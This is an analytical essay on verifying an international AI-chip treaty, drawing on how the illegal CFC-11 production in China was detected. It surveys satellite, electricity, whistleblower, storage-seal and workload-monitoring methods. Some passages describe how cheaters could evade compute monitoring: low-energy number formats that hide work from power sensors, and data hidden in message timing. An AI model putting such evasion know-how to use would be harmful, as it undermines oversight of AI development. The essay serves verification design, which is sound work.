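From 2002 to 2012 the atmosphere held roughly 6 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 104,000 tonnes broke down each year. The amount in the air fell by only 51,000 tonnes (0.85%) a year, so new emissions must have made up the other 53,000. Using more detailed models, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018).

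They then found that the decline in concentration had slowed to 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Emissions averaged 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%.

The apparent increase could have had an innocent explanation. Changes in the winds could have slowed the movement of CFC-11 into the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues simulated this and concluded that it might account for as much as half of the increase, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and the simulations reproduced this only when emissions in the north went up. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, and American emissions were falling even though the United States had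 many old buildings. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

The measurements also hinted at where the CFC-11 was coming from. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia was also rich in CFC-11, but only after 2012.

Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018, more than five years after emissions began to rise. Some of them had presented the slowdown at conferences in 2016, when they were still asking whether the weather had caused it. Any indirect measure of a treaty violation is likely to take similarly long, because distinguishing a small change from natural variation requires several years of data.

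### Who was making it?

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, close enough to China to detect individual plumes of polluted air, and ran weather models backwards to trace the plumes to their sources. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because many industrial regions have no station nearby.

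EIA had reached the factories sooner by talking to their customers. Its report *Blowing It* came out in July 2018, less than two months after the first paper. EIA had contacted 21 companies in the Chinese foam business, and 18, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11. EIA calculated that use on the scale they described could explain most of the extra emissions. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

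Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* describes how the companies avoided getting caught. One kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show" during inspections. Local officials would warn another before the city's environmental bureau came to check, telling it to shut the factory, and the workers would hide. CFC-11 producers moved their plants often. Fines ranged from about $750 to $150,000.

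Some Chinese officials had known about the illegal production for years. According to EIA, environmental officials in Shandong wrote in a 2016 report that there was "still a large volume of illegally produced CFC-11" in the foam industry. The treaty gave them no way to tell anyone abroad, and other governments had no reason to ask, because China's reported figures looked fine.

### What China's inspectors found

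China reported in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) that its environment ministry demolished two illegal CFC-11 factories in July 2018. One was behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning province and the other was in an idle machinery plant in Henan. The ministry destroyed a third in Henan in May 2019. Together the three held about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, its main raw material.

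Even if all the raw material had become CFC-11, the total would have been about 260 tonnes, or 2% of the extra emissions the scientists had measured for a single year. The ministry also inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and tested products from 394 of them. It punished six for using CFC-11, whereas EIA had found 18 users among 21 companies. EIA's companies may not have been typical, but the companies the ministry inspected had also had weeks to hide their stocks after the story broke. Anyone with only the inspectors' results would probably have concluded that the problem was small.

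China's more promising step was to control the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. Only 16 companies produced it, as a by-product of making other chemicals. The ministry sent teams to watch all 16 continuously from June 2019 and ordered the companies to install meters to track their output. It also gave the provinces portable gas detectors, and ten chemical companies set up a hotline with rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000) for tips.

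The violation largely stopped, whatever the inspections missed. Measurements published in 2021 showed that global emissions of CFC-11 fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall, with a large margin of error, so producers elsewhere may have stopped too. Exposure probably caused much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride started falling a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions, which suggests that some producers were already cutting back in 2017.

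Air samples showed that someone was cheating, and roughly where, but not how much CFC-11 the factories made. Most of it went into foam and hasn't escaped yet, so estimates of average production from 2013 to 2018 still range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

The Chinese government also had good reasons to cooperate. Private firms were breaking its laws, and it lost little by closing them. A government that was secretly making AI chips would not close its own factory in response to a paper by foreign scientists.

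### Production that the treaty allows

The feedstock exemption is very large. According to UNEP, countries reported making almost 654,000 tonnes of supposedly phased-out substances in 2023, 97% of which was CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform (a solvent). Most of it presumably went to permitted uses. The extra CFC-11 emissions that caused alarm were equal to 2% of the reported total.

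Companies may lawfully produce carbon tetrachloride if they destroy it or turn it into something else, and this exemption probably helped to supply the illegal factories. Making 25,000 tonnes of CFC-11, the low end of the estimates, takes at least 28,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so a careful account of the 16 Chinese producers' output would probably have revealed a large gap long before 2018.

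Lawful production can also cause emissions without any diversion. *Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* (Western et al., 2023) found that emissions of five less common CFCs rose over that decade, when production for uses that release them was supposed to have ended. Weighted by their effect on ozone, the emissions grew from 1,600 to 4,200 tonnes a year. Three of the gases, CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115, probably escape from factories that make hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later replacement for CFCs, where they are used as feedstock or formed as by-products. The source of CFC-13 and CFC-112a is less clear. The effect on the ozone layer is small so far, and the emissions could have risen without anyone breaking the treaty.

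The protocol's controls also don't cover a gas once it is part of a manufactured product, and a Chinese seller told EIA that CFC-11 mixed into the liquid ingredients for foam could leave the country without a licence. A chip treaty with a similar gap would let AI chips cross borders inside cars or medical scanners. The treaty would also face pressure for exemptions, perhaps for weather forecasting, military systems or academic research. Even exemptions with a respectable purpose would give a cheater a lawful reason to own the machines that make AI chips. Negotiators could set a numerical limit on each exemption and require the same wafer and memory counts at exempt factories as at other factories.

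### Changes since 2018

The parties have since adopted several decisions on monitoring. One in 2021 called for better measurement of the atmosphere, and another in 2022 asked for a list of the regions that no station covers. China planned to start building its own monitoring stations in 2021 and using them in 2022. But a government that controls the nearest station could withhold awkward data, so foreign stations will still matter. Countries also commissioned studies of the treaty's institutions, but in June 2023 EIA was still calling for a full review of verification and enforcement under the protocol.

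EIA (2025) points out that developing countries as a group have reported producing more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014. Under the treaty's formula, this means they export more than they import, even though rich countries were supposed to have stopped nearly all use by 2020. The exports may be lawful, for example if they supply rich countries' remaining permitted uses, but this is hard to confirm without records that follow each shipment to its buyer.

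### What could replace the air samples?

Montzka's team could sample the air over Hawaii without anyone's permission, and the method detected emissions from factories that no government had declared. AI chips release no such lasting trace. Running them uses electricity and produces heat, but so does running a lawful data centre, and chips in storage do neither. Several other measures might partly make up for this.

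Inspectors could buy chips on the open market, as EIA obtained foam, and look them up in the factories' registers. A chip with no entry would be strong evidence of a secret factory or a false declaration. If undeclared chips made up 1% of sales, about 300 random purchases would very probably include one. Purchases from second-hand dealers would not be a random sample, but inspectors could also examine rented servers. This approach would catch private companies that made chips for profit, but not a government that kept all of its secret output.

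Prices might help too. If a production cap is working, chips should become scarcer and more expensive to rent. If the rental price fell for no apparent reason, inspectors would have grounds to look for unreported supply. But a weak economy or more efficient software could also lower prices, so a drop would be a better reason to ask questions than to accuse anyone of cheating.

Verifiers could also monitor the AI models that countries release. If a country released a model far more capable than its declared chips could have trained with known methods, either it would have undeclared chips or its researchers would have found a better method. Atmospheric scientists face a similar problem in separating new CFC-11 emissions from a change in the winds, but they have good models of the winds, and nobody has an equally good model of progress in algorithms. A country could also avoid detection by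 keeping its best model secret.

A more dependable approach, as with the carbon tetrachloride meters, is to measure an input that every illegal producer needs. For AI chips, the best candidate is high-bandwidth memory. Counting it requires access to factories, unlike air sampling, but can reveal a shortfall within weeks. A chip treaty would probably have to depend on such counts, with market samples and prices as a rough check.

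### Cheap substitutes and slow damage

CFCs were fairly easy to give up. Manufacturers found substitutes for nearly every use, often at little extra cost, and the public hardly noticed the change. Even so, some companies cheated for a small saving. A foam company told EIA that the legal alternative cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) more per tonne than CFC-11, and some companies also thought CFC-11 made better foam. At that rate, 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes of illegal gas saved the whole industry between $4 million and $15 million a year. Fifteen million dollars would buy fewer than 500 H100s at the 2025 price. AI chips have no comparable substitute, and a company or state that kept making them while others stopped could gain vastly more.

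Governments also had room for error, because the ozone layer responds to the total amount of chlorine that builds up over decades. Several years of cheating therefore did limited harm. If emissions stay down, the illegal CFC-11 should add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere, even though much of it is still in foam and will leak out slowly.

A five-year delay in detecting illegal production could defeat a chip treaty. In that time, even 16 H100s could reach MIRI's training limit. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it in minutes, and closing the factory that made the chips won't remove the copies. The Montreal Protocol could rely on self-reported figures because outsiders had years to notice errors. A ban on AI chips would need inspectors in known factories from the first day and a way to find unknown factories within months.

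## Could hidden chips or hidden factories be found?

A state could cheat by running AI chips in a secret data centre, keeping them switched off in a warehouse, or making new ones in a secret factory. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat while it runs. Stored chips do neither, so inspectors would have to rely on purchase records and people who know where the chips are. A factory is usually larger than a data centre or warehouse and needs a constant supply of specialised goods.

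| Evidence | Running data centre | Chips in storage | Secret factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment, power lines, construction work | An ordinary warehouse | A very large building with its own gas and water plants |
| Electricity and heat | High, steady use day and night | Almost none | High, steady use day and night |
| Purchase records | Chips, servers, cooling equipment | Chips and servers only | Lithography machines, spare parts, chemicals |
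| People who know | Builders, technicians, AI researchers | A few guards and officials | Hundreds or thousands of engineers and suppliers |

### Seeing data centres from above

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but removing that heat usually takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, which does not look unusual from above.

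Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect satellites to be reliable only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are weak evidence, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but the test didn't involve deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tried to hide its data centres, nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

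Scher and colleagues are more confident about finding the largest sites. These need transmission lines that show up even in public satellite images, and burying the lines would be slow and visible. They also suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter, because a cheater might take over a plant that already has a large power supply. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, and nobody could hide a site of that size. The invented state's 1,000 chips would draw about 1.6 megawatts including cooling, far below the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

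Images can also expose false statements about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of Colossus and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with their owners' announcements and reports inconsistencies. Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can bar them from its airspace.

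### Following the electricity

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates the power used by 16 H100s, the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under MIRI's draft. Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60%, so the cluster uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. It would therefore be hard to hide in an ordinary house.

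About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most of them use much less at night. Parshall compares them by their load factor:

load factor = average power use ÷ peak power use

Chips that train a model around the clock have a load factor close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9, so inspectors could visit every building above that level.

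Power companies have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A cheater who paid for the electricity would leave no gap between the two, but the unusually steady consumption would still be visible.

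Chips are harder to find if they share a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that the customer must use at least five times as much power as the chips to mask them, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could mask 16 H100s. But 16 chips are slow, so a cheater would need many sites to train a large model. The sites would use a method called distributed training, in which each one trains its own copy of the model and they periodically exchange updates. If N sites could be hiding chips, k of them are, and inspectors visit n at random, then:

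chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

The table shows how many visits inspectors would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The last row extends Parshall's calculation to MIRI's limit.

| Operations in the training run | 16-chip sites needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁴ | 1 or 2 | 90,000 to 110,000 |

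For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Catching a run of 10²⁶ operations this way looks feasible, but catching one at MIRI's limit doesn't. The figures also depend on inspectors always recognising the chips when they visit the right site.

Larger clusters are easier to find but finish training a model sooner. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could hide 2,048 chips, so inspectors could visit nearly all of them within two years. But at the training speed assumed earlier, 2,048 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. Inspectors would probably arrive long after the cheater had copied the finished model.

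Parshall also assumes that the electricity data has not been falsified, and he leaves out sites that generate their own power. These assumptions are reasonable for a government looking for private cheaters, but not for foreign inspectors who suspect the government itself. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expected that the American and Chinese governments could build covert projects with more computing power than outsiders could. Plan A describes a hypothetical secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, whose power use might not appear in utility records. Foreign inspectors would want their own meters on the power network, but the United States alone has around 200,000 lines carrying electricity from substations to customers.

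### MIRI's ratings by cluster size

In an appendix to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chips, both for a government searching its own territory and for foreign inspectors. The ratings are their judgements, not measured detection rates. The table gives the ratings for foreign inspectors, where "high" means very useful and "some" means somewhat useful but unreliable.

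| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Deadline for registration | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Mandatory reporting | High | High | High | High | High |
| Supply-chain tracking | High | High | High | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |
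| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Black-market monitoring | – | High | High | High | High |
| Satellites and aircraft | High | High | Some | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | High | High | – | – | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Storage and compensation schemes | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | – | Some | Some |
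| Sting operations | – | – | – | – | – |

Interviews are rated higher for domestic authorities, who can question far more people. So are sting operations against small clusters, because domestic authorities can pose as chip dealers. Whistleblowers are rated lower in the domestic case. Electricity monitoring gets no credit below 10,000 H100-equivalents in either list, which looks too pessimistic for a domestic search given Parshall's results.

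The times in the table assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, two and a half times the training speed used earlier, so 16 chips take two years here instead of five. Each deadline roughly matches how long the smallest cluster in its group would need to reach MIRI's limit, but larger clusters in the group could reach it much sooner. One with 9,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in about 31 hours, yet wouldn't have to be registered until Day 10. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this risk by having governments track every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement begins. They also want officials at the biggest data centres on the first day, to stop anyone smuggling chips out.

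Most of the world's chips are in large clusters, so registering those first would quickly cover most of the stock. Smaller clusters would take much longer, and remote sensing would be little help in finding them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because finding the biggest buildings won't be enough once distributed training lets many data centres act as one. This argument is convincing for chips made after a treaty begins, but inspectors would still have to search for chips that have already disappeared from the records.

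### Purchases and procurement

Public information can link many existing chips to an owner, though often not to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025 had a known corporate owner. They expect investigators could trace most of the others, leaving perhaps a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors with the manufacturers' ledgers should be able to lower that bound, since it comes from public sources.

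Procurement records can show who is using some AI chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses Chinese contract awards to trace chips to their users. One award was for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds evidence that the Chinese military is seeking advanced US-designed chips. These records are useful because many buyers have little reason to hide what they want. A secret project would probably keep its tenders out of public databases or buy through another organisation, so finding nothing in the records would be weak evidence that a state was complying.

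### People who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. Three use devices in or around the chips, so they would be little help with chips that inspectors have never seen. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

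Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews quickly, because neither requires new technology. It is much less clear how well they would work. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes depend on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are. If n people know about a site and each has a chance p of reporting it in a year, then over t years:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

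Suppose p is 0.5%. Two hundred people at a secret data centre would have an 87% chance of producing at least one report within two years. Twenty people would have an 18% chance, and five guards at a warehouse only 5%. The 0.5% is a guess, and the formula assumes that people decide independently. A government could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families, which would make all of them less likely to report.

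A secret project can stay hidden for years even if it employs many people. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands and violated a treaty the country had signed in 1972. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

A treaty could make reporting more likely by offering anonymous channels, rewards and a safe place to live. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds that some scattered networks would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. For example, Parshall's figures imply that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost 34,000 sites if every site obeyed MIRI's limits on both chips and memory, but only about 1,300 if the cheater was willing to break the memory limit.

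Interviews can expose contradictions between people's accounts, but they achieve little when witnesses fear their government, as they did in Iraq. Lie detection might help, although today's polygraphs are unreliable and Baker and colleagues warn that better technology could be abused. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies start by identifying the people and organisations most likely to work on a secret project. Agencies could then interview researchers and those close to them, and look for unusual hiring. This could lead them to a data centre they couldn't have found from above.

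A state can use its own spies without anyone's permission, but it may be unable to show other countries the evidence without exposing a source. This problem also helps explain why no country has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human spies more important by flooding other channels with disinformation and possibly making electronic communications less secure. It also says that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where spies will meet their sources. Recruiting an informant inside a secret project may therefore become both more valuable and more difficult.

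### Finding a secret factory

A secret factory for advanced chips is probably the easiest of the three to rule out at present. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. It would also need lithography machines that ASML can account for, or similar machines from China's young industry. Inspectors could also trace its regular deliveries of gases, chemicals and spare parts.

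Making only a few chips wouldn't make a secret factory much easier to hide. At the 42 working dies per wafer assumed earlier, 24 wafers would be enough for the logic dies of 1,000 H100-class chips. But making even one wafer requires nearly all the machines needed to make a thousand, so a factory can't shrink in proportion to its output. A cheater would find it easier to make the extra wafers inside a known fab, where inspectors would have to detect them by counting wafers and memory.

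Intelligence agencies have found secret plants smaller than a chip factory. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009, before it began operating. But they already knew that Iran was enriching uranium elsewhere and were watching the country closely. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert chip factories to become more feasible if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, but they think the factories would still be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

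### Combining the methods

Several unreliable methods can work well together. If three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a site and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

In practice, the same precaution often defeats several methods. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state's security service manages to block all three. Each method must then succeed about 71% of the time when the service fails to keep its overall chance at 50%. The chance that at least one method succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.286³), or about 68%. Adding a fourth or fifth method that the service would block in the same cases would not raise it above 70%.

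Inspectors should therefore choose methods that would not all fail for the same reason. Satellite images, infrared images and electricity records all work poorly if the chips are switched off. A foreign manufacturer's ledger and a whistleblower's testimony could still reveal the chips, and the cheating state would have to counter each in a different way.

Whether 87.5% is enough depends on what the cheater hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, which says that a rational state cheats only if its chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If a state values success nine times as much as it fears the penalty, it will cheat unless it thinks it has at least a 90% chance of being caught. Deterring a state that believed a secret AI project would give it lasting military dominance might require an even higher chance.

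In a supplement to Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates how much AI compute a well-run Chinese programme could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before the agreement. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, or 200,000 to 2.8 million of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents. The median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The researchers say they disagreed among themselves about covert projects and remain very uncertain, so the interval is best read as informed opinion.

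### Chips in storage

Chips in unpowered storage are the hardest to find because most of the physical methods don't work on them. By a rough estimate, 100,000 H100s packed in their servers would fit in one medium-sized warehouse that looked like thousands of others. Inspectors would have to discover a gap in the sales records, find someone willing to talk, or search the right building by luck.

Hidden chips lose some of their value as they age. Parshall cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys is growing 1.37-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar spent on new chips after five years would buy almost five times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the hidden ones did. If everyone else keeps building data centres, a hidden cache also soon becomes a small part of the world's capacity.

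A ban on new chips would slow this decline. Parshall assumes that hardware would improve by 6% a year under a MIRI-style agreement. At that rate, new chips would be only a third better value after five years. If other states had destroyed their chips, the cheater's old ones might give it the most AI compute in the world. Chips in dry storage probably wear out much more slowly than chips in use, but once a secret project started running them, it would struggle to replace any that failed.

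Better algorithms would make the old chips more dangerous. Parshall's figures for the same kind of agreement include a 50% annual improvement in algorithms. If the cheater could use those improvements, then after five years 1,000 stored chips could do the work of about 7,600. A secret laboratory might continue such research even if the agreement banned it.

Slower progress also lets a small cluster spend longer on one model. A training run isn't worth starting if a later one, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. Adding the annual growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending gives the longest run worth starting:

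longest useful run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + algorithm growth + spending growth)

Parshall calculates that a small hidden cluster would have about four and a half months to train a competitive model at today's rates, and about two years, roughly five times as long, under a MIRI-style agreement.

To train a model on stored chips, their owner would have to move them to a building with enough power and cooling, so inspectors could watch the data centres that a treaty had emptied. The invented state's 1,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit after running for about a month, so monthly visits might come too late. Inspectors could instead seal the power connections and install alarms that alert them immediately if anyone restores the supply.

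## Would switching off or monitoring chips be easier to verify than destroying them?

The alarms that could guard an empty data centre's power supply would work just as well in a data centre full of chips. Instead of destroying its chips, a state that declares them could therefore put them in sealed storage, leave them in their racks with the power off, or keep using them while inspectors monitor the work. These options preserve more value than destruction, but they need continuing checks.

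| | Destruction | Sealed storage | Supervised power-off | Monitored use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Each chip is real, on the register and shredded | The seals are intact and the crates still hold the same chips | No power reaches the chips and none have left | All computing matches what the owner declared |
| How often | Once | Cameras and alarms all the time, visits every few weeks | Cameras and alarms all the time, visits at short notice | All the time |
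| Secrets exposed | Almost none | Almost none | The layout of the data centre | Possibly code, data, models and customers' requests |
| Value lost | All of it | Income during storage, plus ageing | Income while off, plus ageing | The banned uses, plus the cost of monitoring |
| Time to reverse | Months or years, depending on the chip factories | Days to weeks | Hours to days | Minutes |

The last row matters most to inspectors, because they have to notice a violation before the owner has reversed the measure and used the chips.

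### Storage and power-off

To verify that chips stayed in storage, inspectors would test a sample, close the crates with numbered seals and watch the building with cameras they controlled. On later visits they would open a few crates and test the chips again, since seals can fail. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s stores them in eight-chip servers, and a technician needs two hours to reinstall each server. A hundred technicians would need about a month to reinstall all 12,500 servers. They could reinstall 1,000 chips in a few hours, but those chips would then have to run for a month to reach MIRI's training limit.

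Switching chips off in their racks is quicker to arrange but also quicker to undo. Inspectors would lock the circuit breakers open, put meters on the supply cables and look for generators. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* website, mentions this kind of check as one benefit of gathering chips in declared facilities. But 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit about seven hours after the owner restored the power. An alarm would alert other governments immediately, but they could do very little in seven hours. Removing the transformers and storing them elsewhere would give those governments more time.

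Seals can reveal that a country is breaking a freeze, but they can't prevent it from doing so. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under a 1994 deal with the United States, and IAEA inspectors watched the plants and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The outside world knew at once, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

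Keeping chips idle is also expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, it can earn about $17,500 a year. An owner who switches it off for two years gives up roughly its 2025 purchase price, even after saving on electricity. If newer chips are still being made, the idle chip also falls behind them. Over a long agreement, storing chips or switching them off therefore costs owners nearly as much as destroying them, and mainly preserves the option of starting again.

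### How inspectors could monitor use

Monitoring would begin with a log of what the chips do. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how much compute they spend on AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Dean and Larsen propose a log in which each entry includes details such as the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. Their example company spends 66% of its compute on making AI more capable without restraints, and 20% under a slowdown. They hope to achieve a 6% error, which would let such a company reach 26%, nearly a third more than its allowance.

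Lifland argues that nearly every plan short of switching chips off needs these disclosures, including plans that only delay training runs. If companies kept researching better methods during a delay, they would build up unused progress and could advance suddenly when training resumed. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish research from serving customers, which is harder than checking whether a chip is on.

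Inspectors can check the log by picking entries at random and repeating the calculations on a cluster that both sides trust. For a long training run, they can repeat the stretch between two saved copies of the model. As with dummy chips, about 300 random checks would very probably expose an operator who had falsified 1% of the entries. Two correct runs of the same calculation can differ slightly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore need to control the order or allow a small discrepancy. Re-running can show that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else.

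Network taps could help with the rest. A tap copies the traffic on a cable. According to nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, it can record just the message headers and a digital fingerprint of the contents, while the operator keeps the contents. Inspectors can later demand the data behind a random selection of fingerprints. Under the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator would enter that data into a secure system that discloses only what the two sides have agreed. The operator can also check what the inspectors' tap sends out by putting its own tap on it.

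According to nacicankaya's estimates, taps on the cables leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, and taps on the links between chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million for the external taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. The internal taps are useful because chips training a model together must constantly exchange results. They would probably sample this traffic, since there is too much to record in full.

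Copper links inside a rack are harder to tap than fibre. An optical tap can split off some of the light, but a copper tap has to read and resend the signal, and nacicankaya expects that preparing to manufacture one would take at least a year. Taps between racks would miss a job that stayed inside a single rack. If the rack held 72 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, the job could reach MIRI's limit in about five months. The operator would still have to get the finished model out of the building, perhaps by hiding data in the timing of ordinary messages.

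### What a power sensor can tell

Power sensors sit outside the chip, where the operator can't reprogram them. But the total energy a chip uses is a poor guide to how much work it did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy needed for one operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format. Even if inspectors know the format, a cheater can do the declared work with numbers that take little energy to process and use the energy saved for other work.

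In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, this trick hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. Their worst-case upper bound is 116%, which is possible because the hidden work can use a faster format. Re-running the declared work and adding several strict assumptions lowers the bound to 5.9%. One assumption is that inspectors know the chip's clock speed, but they don't yet have a deployable way to find it out. Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the result to a whole data centre. If the 5.9% bound held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach MIRI's limit in about two days.

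The pattern of power use over time is more revealing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current-sensing coil on a chip's power supply and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A detection program that had learned only the patterns of idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between inference and hidden training, the program detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

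It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the sensor with other evidence or make it less sensitive. A single alarm is a weak basis for estimating the rate, but in April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) had reported that no published study measured false alarms for power-based detection of training. A more worrying result is that the method can fail without inspectors noticing. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording "permitted" work, the program may learn to treat training as normal.

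### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could also keep their own secure record of what they run. Baker and colleagues think this might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but inspectors would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. China is very unlikely to trust records from American chips, as is the United States to trust those from Huawei's. Many existing chips might also need replacing, because their security features aren't good enough.

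Cryptography may reduce the need for trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given answer came from it, and suggests that such proofs could help verify a slowdown. These proofs cover only the answers a company submits, so they don't show what its other chips were doing.

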